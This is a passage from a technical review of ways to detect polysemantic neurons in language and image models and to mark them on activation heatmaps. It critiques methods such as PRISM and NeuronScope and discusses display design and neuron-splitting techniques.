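Even when the ranges overlap, looking below a neuron's highest activations can reveal a concept that other tests miss. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) divides a neuron's activations, from zero to the maximum, into eight ranges of equal width and plots the share of inputs in each range that belong to each class. Neuron 136, in an image model, responds to snow at its highest activations and to dogs at lower ones. Methods that describe only the top activations mention snow but not dogs. Since sled dogs appear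 in snow, it would be worth checking whether the dog pictures also contain snow before calling the two concepts unrelated.

### Clustering the activating examples

Clustering needs no labels. It starts with the inputs that activate the neuron and looks for groups among them. The best-documented method for language models is PRISM, which Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues present in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025). It has five steps:

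1. **Sample excerpts.** PRISM runs the model on 512-token excerpts of web text and averages the neuron's activation over each excerpt. It then takes 1,000 excerpts at evenly spaced ranks between the 99th and 100th percentiles of these averages.
2. **Embed them.** A sentence encoder, a separate language model, turns each excerpt into a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. **Cluster them.** The k-means algorithm divides the vectors into k groups, with k = 5. It assigns each vector to the nearest of five centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups settle.
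4. **Label each cluster.** Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large language model, reads the 20 excerpts in the cluster with the highest average activations and writes a short description. Square brackets mark the most active tokens.
5. **Score the labels.** The encoder turns the five labels into vectors, and PRISM averages the cosine similarity over all ten pairs. A low average suggests that the neuron is polysemantic.

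The first step ranks excerpts by their average activation, so it favours activity spread across many tokens. A single activation of 6.0 among 512 tokens gives an average of only 0.012, so PRISM may miss a concept that causes such peaks if something else causes weak responses throughout a text.

The second and third steps group excerpts by the meaning of the whole text, which may have little to do with what the neuron responds to. For example, a sentence encoder would probably separate the texts for the earlier Llama neuron that responds to the letters "ab", because those texts cover many subjects. The labels would then be similar only if Gemini noticed the letters each time. This is harder because Gemini is prompted to give overarching concepts without quoting the texts.

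A builder can avoid the outside encoder by comparing the neuron's own inputs across texts. One way is to compute a neuron embedding, which multiplies each number in the neuron's input by the corresponding weight. Suppose a neuron has weights (2, 1). A text about databases gives it the input (3, 0) and a text about cricket gives it (0, 6). Both produce a sum of 6, but the products are (6, 0) and (0, 6), so the two texts fall into different groups. Two texts on different subjects would fall into the same group if their products were similar. PURE and DUNE, two methods for splitting neurons, similarly cluster inputs by the contributions of earlier units.

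PRISM is also slow. Kopf and colleagues report about nine minutes per neuron on one high-end GPU. At that rate, the 11,008 neurons in one layer of Olmo 3 7B would take about 69 days, although sharing the model's computation between neurons should reduce this.

### From five labels to a decision

A simple example shows how the score behaves. Suppose two labels for the same concept have a similarity of 0.8 and two labels for different concepts have a similarity of 0.2. Five labels form ten pairs:

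| Labels per concept | Pairs within a concept | Pairs across concepts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 4 and 1 | 6 | 4 | 0.56 |
| 3 and 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.44 |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 3 | 7 | 0.38 |
| 1 each for five concepts | 0 | 10 | 0.20 |

For the four-to-one split, the calculation is (6 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2)/10 = 0.56.

Kopf and colleagues treat the score as a matter of degree, so a builder who wants a yes-or-no flag has to choose a cut-off. In this example, a cut-off of 0.68 flags every neuron with two or more concepts, while a cut-off of 0.5 misses the four-to-one split. Real labels are less consistent than those in the example. If Gemini describes a neuron's single concept in five different ways and the labels have an average similarity of 0.5, that neuron scores lower than the four-to-one split, and no cut-off can classify both correctly.

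The right cut-off also depends on the sentence encoder, since encoders differ in how similar they rate unrelated texts. The builder can calibrate the cut-off by scoring neurons with simple behaviour, such as those that detect a single word, and sets of labels drawn at random from different neurons. The cut-off should lie between the two groups' scores. If the groups overlap a lot, the score is unsuitable for flagging polysemantic neurons.

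The name of Kopf and colleagues' polysemanticity score can mislead readers, because a high value means that the labels are similar and the neuron is probably monosemantic. One passage in their paper describes the score the other way round. Anyone who colours neurons by this score should state which end of the scale means polysemantic.

Fixing k at 5 has several effects:

- **Small concepts can disappear.** If 970 of the 1,000 excerpts concern databases and 30 concern cricket, k-means may reduce the total distance more by dividing the databases into five groups than by separating the cricket. All five labels then describe databases.
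- **Concepts have to share clusters if there are more than five.** Gemini may then name only one of them or write something vague.
- **The score ignores the sizes of the clusters.** A four-to-one split of the labels does not mean that 80% of the excerpts concern the first concept.
- **The cut-off works for only one value of k.** With two concepts and an even split of the labels, the score in this example is 0.20 for k = 2, 0.40 for k = 4 and 0.47 for k = 10.

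Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number of clusters cannot guarantee that the labels cover all of a neuron's concepts, or even the main ones. In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues make the same criticism of methods for image networks and propose a method that chooses the number of clusters for each neuron automatically.

### How well PRISM's labels predict activations

To test a label, Kopf and colleagues asked Gemini to write ten texts that contained the labelled concept. They ran these texts and 1,000 random control texts through the model and calculated the AUROC from the neuron's average activation on each text. They tested about 60 neurons or SAE features per model, spread over three layers. The last row of the table gives the best competing method, each of which writes one description per neuron or feature:

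| Description | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | GPT-2 Small SAE features | Gemma Scope SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, mean of five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Best single description | 0.64 (GPT-Explain) | 0.59 (Transluce) | 0.57 (Output-Centric) | 0.62 (Neuronpedia) |

PRISM's best-of-five scores for neurons are far higher than the other methods' scores, but its mean score is level with GPT-Explain's on GPT-2 XL and below that of Transluce's method on Llama.

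Scoring PRISM by the best of its five descriptions favours it, because the other methods have only one. With ten test texts and 1,000 controls, the AUROC of a description unrelated to the neuron averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 due to chance. The best of five such descriptions averages about 0.61.

A randomisation check in the appendix to *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* shows a similar effect. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the mean score fell to 0.52, but the best of five wrong descriptions still scored 0.65, as high as GPT-Explain's single genuine description. In a second check, they formed clusters from random sentences, and the best label scored 0.68 and the mean was 0.54. PRISM's genuine labels do better than both controls, so they contain real information about the neurons, but its score of 0.85 should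 be compared with a baseline of about 0.65 rather than 0.5.

The mean may understate PRISM's performance because it includes labels for minor concepts, which a single-description method can leave out. A fairer comparison uses one PRISM description per neuron (k = 1), which gave an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.64 for GPT-Explain. Some of PRISM's advantage therefore seems to come from its choice of excerpts or from the model that writes the labels, rather than from describing several concepts. With k = 10, the best label scored 0.88 and the mean was 0.61.

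The results also depend on which language model writes the test texts:

| Writer of the test texts | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, mean of five | GPT-Explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Phi-4 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues conclude that the methods' ranking is stable. This is true for the best of five, but PRISM's mean is slightly below GPT-Explain's with all three alternative writers. Gemini 1.5 Pro also wrote PRISM's labels, and a model may be better at writing texts that fit its own descriptions.

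Kopf and colleagues also conclude that neurons yield more reliable descriptions than SAE features, which is surprising because researchers train sparse autoencoders to obtain features that are easier to interpret. The comparison is weak because the neurons and features come from different models, GPT-2 XL and Llama for the neurons and GPT-2 Small and Gemma for the features. Llama's neurons and GPT-2 Small's features have almost equal means (0.52 and 0.51). The Gemma features were the most monosemantic units in the study by the similarity score, so a unit can have consistent labels that predict its activations poorly.

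To check the similarity score, Kopf and colleagues compared each neuron's five labels with five labels drawn at random from other neurons. A neuron's own labels were usually much more similar to one another than the random ones were, but in Llama they were often barely more similar. The researchers suggest that Llama's neurons respond to more varied concepts. But Llama's labels also predicted activations hardly better than chance on average, so they may vary because they are wrong, and a low score is not enough to flag a Llama neuron as polysemantic.

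In the second check, seven people labelled the clusters for eight neurons or features and rated how varied the labels were. Their ratings agreed well with PRISM's scores. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, for example, the human score was 0.40 and PRISM's was 0.38. The agreement supports using cosine similarity to compare labels, but it does not test the clusters, because the participants saw the same ones as Gemini.

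### Counting concepts with NeuronScope

A count of concepts is easier to understand than an average similarity. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, produce one by clustering written explanations instead of texts. They use GPT-4o, a large language model, for most of the work:

1. **Draft.** GPT-4o reads texts that strongly activate the neuron and writes broad explanations that include every plausible trigger.
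2. **Decompose.** It splits the explanations into separate conditions, each a full sentence about when the neuron activates.
3. **Cluster.** An embedding model turns the sentences into vectors, and an algorithm called HDBSCAN groups those that lie close together. HDBSCAN chooses the number of groups itself. Liu and colleagues allow groups of only two sentences, and the number of groups is the neuron's concept count.
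4. **Refine.** GPT-4o rewrites one explanation from each group up to five times, with eight candidates per round. As in the tests by Choi and colleagues, a candidate's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

Liu and colleagues applied this to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. The average counts were:

| Position in the model | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-4B |
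|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 in all three | 5.05 | 2.48 | 2.29 |
| Layer 10 in Llama, 9 in the others | 5.53 | 2.49 | 2.37 |
| Layer 20 in Llama, 18 in the others | 4.70 | 2.22 | 2.26 |
| Layer 31 in Llama, 25 in the others | 4.48 | 2.32 | 2.42 |

The counts do not reliably show how many unrelated concepts a neuron responds to. Liu and colleagues print every stage of the method for Llama's neuron 8893 in layer 5. GPT-4o wrote three explanations and split them into 16 conditions, and the method ended with six explanations. Three of the six concern the "#" sign or the start of a comment in code, and two others concern faulty and unfinished code. Two of the 16 conditions were about calculation, but none of the final explanations mentions it. The method therefore counted related triggers several times and lost one that was different. For another neuron, the three explanations are the name "Rolla",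 towns known for notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. Each description is broader than the one before, and all three could describe a single concept.

The evidence for the method's accuracy is also limited. The main baseline is NeuronScope without the refinement step. Refinement raised the correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama. Some of this gain may come from selection, because refinement keeps the highest-scoring candidate and Liu and colleagues describe no separate set of texts for the final evaluation. The comparison also doesn't test the concept counts, because refinement starts after clustering and leaves them unchanged. The only comparison with an outside method is a table of example descriptions beside those from Transluce's approach, without scores.

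Llama's counts are about twice those of the other models. If this difference comes from the models themselves, Llama's neurons respond to more varied concepts, which would fit the low similarity of its PRISM labels. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference well, since Qwen3-4B is larger than Gemma-2-2B and has almost the same counts.

The procedure could also produce the gap. When GPT-4o can't find a clear pattern in a neuron's texts, it may list more possible triggers, and a longer list forms more groups of two sentences. The scores are consistent with this. Llama's final explanations had correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 with real activations, compared with 0.55 to 0.66 for Gemma and 0.56 to 0.59 for Qwen. PRISM also found Llama's neurons unusually varied, and its labels were worse for Llama than for GPT-2 XL.

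The published results cannot distinguish between these explanations. A fair test would give each neuron the same number of conditions before clustering, and would include sets of conditions taken at random from different neurons. Until someone runs such a test, a display should compare NeuronScope counts only within a single model.

### Where polysemantic neurons lie

An early study, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), used sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from only a few neurons. If a classifier works well with just one neuron, that neuron carries a lot of information about the concept. The researchers tested more than 100 concepts in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, combinations of polysemantic neurons represented many concepts, such as particular compound words. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed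 dedicated to broader properties of the text, such as its language.

A successful probe does not prove that a neuron is monosemantic, and neither does a dark cell in a grid of class means. The study's examples therefore support a difference between early and middle layers, but they do not show what share of the neurons in each is polysemantic.

Later studies found no consistent pattern across layers. PRISM's similarity scores showed no steady rise or fall with depth that held across the four models, though Kopf and colleagues examined only three layers in each. In NeuronScope, Llama's neurons average the most concepts in layer 10 and the fewest in layer 31, while Qwen's average the most in the last layer tested. Within Gemma and within Qwen, the layer averages differ by less than 0.3 concepts. NeuronScope's sample might also hide a pattern, because the 200 most frequently active neurons may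 not resemble the rest of their layer.

Haider and colleagues found that when GPT-2 processed news articles, the activation ranges of hidden-state coordinates for different broad topics overlapped heavily in the early layers and began to separate around layers 5 and 6. This does not show that early coordinates are more polysemantic. An early coordinate may respond to specific words that occur in every topic, so the overlap could mean that the model has not yet identified the topic.

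These studies also measure different things. A neuron that responds to the word "school" in any context is easy to detect with a probe for that word, but PRISM may divide the texts that activate it into education, sport and crime. The builder should therefore test each neuron individually rather than mark or exempt neurons because of their layer.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a neuron with one concept that the test flags as polysemantic. The usual causes are:

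- **One trigger in texts on many subjects.** The trigger may be a word, a few letters or a position in the text. Before accepting a flag, the builder should check whether the active tokens have a shared form or position.
- **Activity on everything.** An always-on neuron appears to respond to every class and every cluster. Comparing the concept with random inputs exposes it.
- **Several descriptions of one concept.** Labels can differ in wording or in breadth. If texts written for one label activate the neuron only when they also fit another, the two labels probably belong together.
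- **Interference.** A second concept is more convincing if it can produce a strong activation, since weak ones may be interference.

A false negative is a polysemantic neuron that the test misses:

- **The second concept is missing from the sample.** It may be absent from the reference dataset, too weak to reach the top 1% of excerpts or too rare to form a cluster. A larger and more varied dataset helps with the first problem, and sampling from several activation ranges helps with the other two.
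- **The second concept produces negative activations.** PRISM's labelling step considers only positive ones. For gated neurons, the builder should run the test separately on negative activations.
- **The labels are vague.** Five labels such as "descriptive text" or "general information" are very similar and give a high score, even if the clusters have nothing in common. An AUROC near 0.5 for all five is a warning sign.

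The builder can use artificial cases to estimate how common these errors are. The builder first runs the full test on excerpts from neurons that each detect a single word. Any neuron the test flags as polysemantic is a false positive. The builder then mixes excerpts from two such neurons, for example 900 from one and 100 from the other, and counts how often the test finds both words. Real neurons will be harder to classify, so these error rates are probably too low.

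Even moderate error rates mislabel many neurons in a large display. Suppose half of the 11,008 neurons in a layer are polysemantic, and the test flags 80% of these and 20% of the rest. It then flags about 4,400 neurons correctly and 1,100 wrongly, and misses another 1,100.

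## Marking polysemantic neurons on the display

After testing the neurons, the builder has to mark the polysemantic ones on the heatmap. Colour already shows activation, so if polysemantic columns were darker than the rest, a reader could not tell a flagged neuron from a highly active one.

*Visual Boosting in Pixel-based Visualizations* (Oelke, Janetzko and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two reasons for emphasising part of a dense grid. A designer may want to emphasise values that the colours already show, such as a few very high cells, and can do this by changing the colour scale. Or the designer may want to emphasise cells because of outside information. Those cells can have any value, so changing the colour scale would destroy the information in the colours or make it much harder to read. Polysemanticity is outside information, because a flagged column can contain both light and dark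 cells.

Making the flagged cells brighter does not work either. Waldner, Karimov and Gröller (2017), in *Exploring Visual Prominence of Multi-Channel Highlighting in Visualizations*, asked eight people whether one dot in a chart of 150 grey dots was brighter than all the others. On a standard lightness scale from 0 to 100, people missed 34% of the dots 10 units brighter than the next brightest, but only 3% at 20 units and 2% at 30. Variation among the other dots made no significant difference. The cells of a heatmap usually cover most of the lightness range, so there is no room for a mark 20 units brighter than all of them.

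### Six ways to mark a column

The mark therefore has to use something other than the lightness of the cells. The minimum widths in this table are rough estimates:

| Mark | Minimum column width | Colour-blind readers | What a reader may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline around the column | 5 pixels | Safe if black or white | Every cell in the column is unusual |
| Glyph (small symbol) above the column | 8 pixels | Safe if the shape carries the meaning | Neurons with the same glyph behave alike |
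| Column order | None | Safe | Neighbouring neurons are related |
| Separate strip for the score | 1 pixel | Safe with a light-to-dark scale | The score is as exact as the activations |
| Hue for each concept | 3 pixels | Poor with more than a few hues | The list of concepts is complete |
| Linked detail panel | None | Safe | Neurons that nobody has opened are unproblematic |

**Outlines** suit small grids. With 200 columns of about nine pixels each, a one-pixel line on either side leaves seven for the activations. A column two pixels wide would be hidden. The outline can also blend into the cells. *Situated Brushing and Linking in Virtual and Augmented Reality* (2026), a paper on highlighting physical products, gives the example of a green outline on a green box. Its designers made the outline change smoothly between green and orange. On a heatmap, a black line beside a white one stays visible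 against any cell and also works in print.

**Glyphs** belong in the margin because, as Oelke and colleagues note, they cover neighbouring cells when placed on a dense grid. *Visual Boosting Techniques for Spatiotemporal Dense Pixel Visualizations* (2026) reports the same problem with the small maps in its own design. Citing earlier work on perception, Oelke and colleagues also recommend using at most two different symbols so that readers can spot them quickly.

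**Column order** can mark polysemantic neurons without taking up space. The builder can put the neurons with the most varied responses on the left and the least varied on the right, but then can't also sort them by their response to a class or cluster similar neurons. Readers may also take neighbouring columns for related neurons. In the 2026 work on dense pixel displays, regions that are far apart on the map can similarly end up side by side in the grid, so hatched gaps separate them. A gap at each score boundary would help here too, though neurons within a group could still look related.

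**A score strip** is a thin row above the grid that has one cell per neuron and uses a separate colour scale. It leaves the activations untouched and works even when each column is one pixel wide. If several neurons share a pixel, the strip should show their lowest and highest scores, or the share of them that are flagged, rather than an average.

**Hue** can show which concept caused each activation, and lightness can show how strong the activation was. This adds little on a grid of classes, because the row label already names the concept, but it can help when the rows are individual inputs. However, pure yellow is much lighter than pure blue, so equal activations can look unequal. A layer may also represent hundreds of concepts, far more than a reader can tell apart by hue. If the builder reuses hues, the same colour means different things in different columns.

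**A detail panel** opens when the user selects a column. It has room for a list of concepts, such as NeuronScope's explanations for each group of triggers, with examples of each. It does not help someone scanning the grid for suspicious columns, and it is missing from a printed figure.

A score strip linked to a detail panel is the best default. The strip covers the whole layer, and the panel explains individual scores. The builder can also sort the columns by score. This follows Oelke and colleagues, who recommend combining techniques that emphasise the same property but advise against using several at once for different properties.

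Combining weak marks is risky, however. In a second experiment with nine people, Waldner and colleagues marked dots by brightness, by sharpness, or by both at half the usual strength. People missed 9% of the targets marked by brightness, 4.6% of those marked by sharpness, and 18% of those marked by both. Each mark should therefore be visible by itself.

### Yes-or-no flags and graded scores

A yes-or-no flag is easy to see, count and filter, but it requires a sharp boundary that may not exist. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a neuron that responds strongly to both donuts and carrots. It classes the neuron as polysemantic, but notes that the distinction is sometimes unclear because a broader concept can cover several narrower ones, as food would cover both donuts and carrots.

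Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found other borderline cases in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, they describe a neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, words that look alike but have unrelated meanings. They call such concepts "conjoined" and place them midway between a shared low-level feature and independent concepts, though they have not ruled out coincidence.

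People's judgements can also fall on either side of a boundary. In a user study for *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), participants judged whether a unit's examples showed one concept, two, or three or more. The researchers counted the last two answers as "polysemantic", averaged the answers and used 50% as the boundary. With 11 participants, a unit can move from 45% to 55% if one person changes their mind. That would reverse the unit's flag but change its score only slightly.

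A graded score is also better for deciding which neurons to examine first. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) presents its index as a screening tool that ranks candidates for closer study. This is a sensible use, since a screening score only needs to put promising neurons near the top, not determine what each one represents.

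The main weakness of a score is that it looks more precise than it is. A reader may think that 0.43 and 0.46 differ meaningfully, when a different sample of texts could reverse their order. Scores from different methods are also not comparable, and a higher score means more polysemantic in some methods and less in others. A good compromise is to draw three or four broad bands on the strip and give the exact number in the panel.

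The strip also needs separate symbols for neurons without a valid score. The four neurons of the running example, with each column divided by its maximum, show why:

| | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test result** | ○ one class | ● several classes | – not selective | – not selective |
| Code | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| French | 11% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Sport | 11% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

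A yes-or-no polysemanticity flag would put n3 and n4, which respond about equally to everything, in the same group as either n1 or n2. Untested neurons also need a symbol, such as hatching. PRISM takes nine minutes per neuron, so a builder may test only a small part of a layer, and readers could assume that a neuron with an empty strip passed.

### Whether to mark the polysemantic or the monosemantic neurons

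If most neurons in a layer are polysemantic, marking them covers the display with marks. Marking only the monosemantic neurons looks tidier, but many of those marks may be wrong even if the test is good. Suppose a layer has 11,000 neurons, of which 10% are monosemantic, and the test is right 90% of the time for both kinds:

| | Monosemantic neurons | Polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,100 | 9,900 |
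| Test result "monosemantic" | 990 | 990 |
| Test result "polysemantic" | 110 | 8,910 |

The display would mark 1,980 neurons as monosemantic, and half of those marks would be wrong. The test mislabels only 10% of polysemantic neurons, but there are nine times as many polysemantic neurons as monosemantic ones.

Marking the polysemantic neurons instead changes what readers notice first, but it doesn't correct the test's errors. It produces 9,020 marks, almost 99% of them correct. The 1,980 unmarked columns are the neurons previously marked monosemantic, and half of them are polysemantic. A reader who assumes that an unmarked column is monosemantic makes the same mistake as one who trusts a false monosemantic mark.

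A second test can reduce the errors. If it is also right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, 891 monosemantic and 99 polysemantic neurons pass both, so 90% of the marks are correct. Two tests that use the same top-activating examples are not independent, because both miss any concept absent from those examples, so the second test should use a different dataset or a lower range of activations.

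The builder can estimate the share of polysemantic neurons by examining a random sample by hand. Goh and colleagues did this for 50 neurons in the last convolutional layer of one CLIP model and classed 76% as interpretable, 18% as polysemantic with interpretable parts and 6% as not yet interpretable. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share runs from 64% to 88%. They also relied on feature visualizations and strongly activating images and words, so they may have missed weaker concepts and underestimated the polysemantic share.

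In a layer like that one, polysemantic neurons are the minority, so marking them makes more sense. But the marks are still unreliable. If 180 of 1,000 neurons are polysemantic, a test that is right 90% of the time correctly flags 162 of them and wrongly flags 82 others, so about a third of the flags are false.

Because the errors are similar either way, it is better to show a result for every tested neuron by default and to avoid the word "monosemantic". The label "one concept found" is more accurate because it allows for concepts the test missed. The builder can reserve a prominent mark for neurons that have also passed a second test.

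### Charts of concept shares by activation range

A detail panel can show how a neuron's concepts vary with the strength of its response. Goh and colleagues used charts of this kind for several CLIP neurons, following an earlier study, *Curve Detectors*. They made each chart in four steps:

1. Divide the neuron's activations into ranges of equal width, from the most negative to the most positive.
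2. Sample a fixed number of images from each range.
3. Have a person sort the images into categories without seeing the activations.
4. Plot the share of each category in each range.

Hiding the activations stops the labeller from placing an ambiguous image in the category that fits its activation. Some bias remains because the labeller chose the categories with a hypothesis about the neuron in mind.

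One chart used more than 400 images for a neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". At high activations, the images mostly showed flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium activations, which are much more common, the neuron seemed to respond mainly to people's ethnicity. A page of top-activating examples would have shown only the national symbols.

A neuron that responds to different categories at different activation levels is not necessarily polysemantic. The Ghana neuron's categories, for example, all relate to one part of the world. Goh and colleagues made a similar chart for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, using about 650 images. More than 90% of the images that produced activations above 30 standard deviations were related to him, and the neuron responded more weakly to associates such as Mike Pence.

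Labelling hundreds of images per neuron is impractical for a whole layer, so *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* makes the chart automatically from ImageNet class labels and broader categories such as "dog". This chart, divided into eight equal ranges, revealed that neuron 136 responds to snow and dogs. For neuron 140, in the same part of ResNet-50, it shows different kinds of birds at different levels, and the researchers consider the neuron mostly monosemantic.

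The automatic chart can show only concepts that have labels. ImageNet gives each image one main class, so the chart cannot show whether neuron 136's dog pictures also contain snow. A chart for a gated neuron would also need ranges below zero.

The upper ranges contain few images, so their shares are unreliable. If the top range has five images and three contain snow, the chart shows 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. Goh and colleagues avoided this by sampling the same number of images from every range, which meant checking the activations of millions of images to fill the most extreme ranges. But equal samples hide how rare strong activations are, so both versions of the chart need a count beside each range, as a page of sampled examples does.

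The lower activation ranges also matter to the network. In an experiment that set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* found that the 100 most strongly activating images out of 50,000 accounted for only about 1.5% of a channel's total effect on the predictions, and the top 10% accounted for 31%.

These charts also show precision but not recall, as Goh and colleagues warn. Precision is the share of inputs in an activation range that contain a concept, and recall is the share of the concept's inputs that activate the neuron. For example, a dataset might have 20 million tokens, 50,000 of them about cricket. Of these, 1,000 might activate a neuron at 2 to 3, where no other tokens fall, while the other 49,000 stay below 1. The chart would then show 100% cricket between 2 and 3, although the neuron responds clearly to only 2% of cricket tokens.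 The other 49,000 would make up about 0.2% of the lowest range, too little to see.

To show recall, the builder needs a second chart with the distribution of activations for each concept. Goh and colleagues made one for the Trump neuron by searching the web for photographs of 11 people speaking at a microphone and plotting the median activation for each person. They note that inputs collected this way may not be representative.

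### What designers have tried

There appears to be no published controlled comparison of ways to mark polysemantic neurons. The experiments by Waldner and colleagues come closest, but they used scatter plots and had only 17 participants in total. Oelke and colleagues based their comparison of techniques on perception research and left a user study to others. *Visual Highlighting for Situated Brushing and Linking* (2024) compares colour, outlines, connecting lines and arrows, but in a setting unrelated to neural networks. It suggests that a thicker outline with more contrast could offer most of the benefits of colouring an object without hiding it. The choice of a score strip and panel therefore rests on general principles, and a builder should test it with the display's intended users.

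When Neuronpedia was still a game, its players discussed how to mark polysemantic neurons. Neel Nanda suggested a button for neurons that looked like a polysemantic mess. The site's developer considered this along with three other ideas: letting players vote for several explanations, encouraging "or" explanations such as "cat or tomato or purple", and adding a warning.

A "mess" button would record useful information that is lost when someone skips a neuron. But it could group neurons that have several clear meanings with neurons that have none, which Goh and colleagues counted separately. A list of the two concepts a neuron responds to is more useful to a reader than a note that someone found it confusing.

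Several meanings can be recorded as one explanation joined by "or" or as separate explanations, and the developer saw problems with both. An "or" explanation becomes unwieldy with four or five concepts, and players might submit the same list in a different order. Separate explanations can split the vote. One user gave the example of a neuron that responds to the letter "c" in the middle of a word and to towns near Berlin. If five players vote for the letter, five for the towns and six for "short words", the vaguest explanation wins. If the ten players who chose the letter or the towns can vote for both, each of these correct explanations gets ten votes. Separate explanations with several votes per person are therefore the better design for a detail panel that accepts contributions.

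Some players also worried that seeing other people's explanations would influence their own. A mark could have the same effect, because someone who sees "polysemantic" before reading the examples may look for a second concept until they find one. When people check the test's results by hand, the display should hide the marks until they have recorded their own judgement.

Davis (2025), in *Visualizing Interpretability*, presents a prototype with three alternatives to the standard grid:

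- **A treemap** shows neurons as nested rectangles coloured by average activation.
- **A Sankey diagram** uses bands of different widths to trace activation through the layers.
- **A hexbin plot** shows how often different combinations of two neurons' activations occur.

None of these views marks polysemantic neurons. The size of each rectangle in the treemap could show a polysemanticity score, but large rectangles would then draw attention regardless of their activation. The hexbin plot could help someone examine two neurons that share a concept, but it would be impractical for a whole layer, since 11,000 neurons form about 60 million pairs.

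The evidence from users is very limited. A chart from Davis's survey of researchers shows two responses, and Davis interviewed one doctoral student. The student stressed that interactive displays are important for forming and checking hypotheses, and worried that researchers might be reluctant to try new tools. Davis had not yet tested the prototype with users, so it doesn't show whether its design ideas work.

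### What a mark should contain

A mark is usable if a reader can find out what it means and check it against the examples. The strip can show only a band or symbol, so the detail panel has to supply the rest. This is a complete entry for an invented neuron:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Neuron | Layer 12, neuron 4310, positive activations only |
| Score | 0.44; lower values mean more varied concepts |
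| Method | PRISM with five clusters, plus the names of the sentence encoder and the model that wrote the labels |
| Dataset | 100 million tokens of English web text, in excerpts of 512 tokens |
| Number of examples | 1,000 excerpts, taken from the top 1% by average activation |
| Concept A | Database queries: 620 excerpts, with a link to all of them |
| Concept B | Cricket reports: 380 excerpts, with a link to all of them |
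| Check by hand | 38 of 50 neurons with scores from 0.40 to 0.50 had at least two unrelated concepts |

The links matter most because they let a reader see when a neuron has been wrongly marked as polysemantic. For example, if the cricket reports all contain tables of scores, the neuron may respond to tabular data, which would also explain its response to databases. Each link should lead to the whole group of examples, including those that activate the neuron only weakly, because a few selected excerpts can make almost any label look convincing.

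The hand check estimates how often the score is wrong. In this example, 76% of the neurons in the band were polysemantic, give or take about 12 percentage points. The entry should also indicate whether the checkers could see the scores.

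## Splitting or replacing neurons so that each column shows one concept

Marking a polysemantic column alerts readers to the problem but doesn't make the column easier to read. The heatmap's builder can instead split a neuron into sub-units, ideally one per concept, or replace all of a layer's neurons with learned features, such as those of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Both approaches produce many more columns, some of which can still be polysemantic.

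### Early methods for splitting a neuron

To separate the concepts in a channel, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, compared activation patterns across its whole layer. They studied a layer of 2,048 channels near the end of the image classifier Inception V3. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the 100 images that activate the channel most strongly.
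2. Compare the images' activations on all 2,048 channels, and merge similar images into clusters until the remaining clusters are further apart than a chosen distance.
3. Run k-means with that number of clusters, remove outliers and drop any cluster with fewer than five images.
4. Average the activations in each cluster and scale the result to length 1. This gives a concept vector, which is a direction in the layer's activation space.

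In a heatmap, the column for a concept vector would show how far each input's activations extend in that direction.

Channel 35 responds to apples and to sports scenes, and the method found a concept vector for each. Three other images showed a net-like pattern, but that cluster was too small to keep. Only 52 of the 100 images remained after the third step, so the final clusters look tidier than the channel's actual responses.

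What counts as a separate concept depends on the chosen distance. Channel 1 responds to underwater scenes, and the method separates scuba divers from the rest at distances of about 14 to 17 but merges them above that. Apples and sports don't merge until about 28. The distance at which two clusters merge is therefore a rough guide to how unrelated they are.

Eight people, including three experts, answered ten questions about concept vectors from the first eight channels. In four questions they had to find the image that did not belong, and everyone answered correctly. In four others they judged a proposed label, and they agreed with it in 31 of 32 answers (97%). In the remaining answer, the participant wanted to change "curvy" to "sinusoidal". This is good evidence that the images for each vector have a common theme. But the participants did not answer the same questions about the original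 channels, so the study doesn't measure how much the split helped.

One weakness of whole-layer activations is that they reflect everything in a picture. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku et al., 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Two pictures with similar vegetation can have very different whole-layer activations if one also contains an aeroplane and the other a boat.

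Dreyer and colleagues therefore compare only the activity that reaches the neuron. They assume that different concepts reach a neuron through different units in the layer below. For example, if a channel responds to both cats and cars, detectors of eyes and fur might cause its response to cats, while detectors of headlights and metal might cause its response to cars.

This assumption can fail in two ways. If the upstream units are also polysemantic, two concepts may arrive through the same units and be put in one cluster. A single concept, such as dogs, may also arrive by two routes, one for front views and one for side views, and the method would then count it twice.

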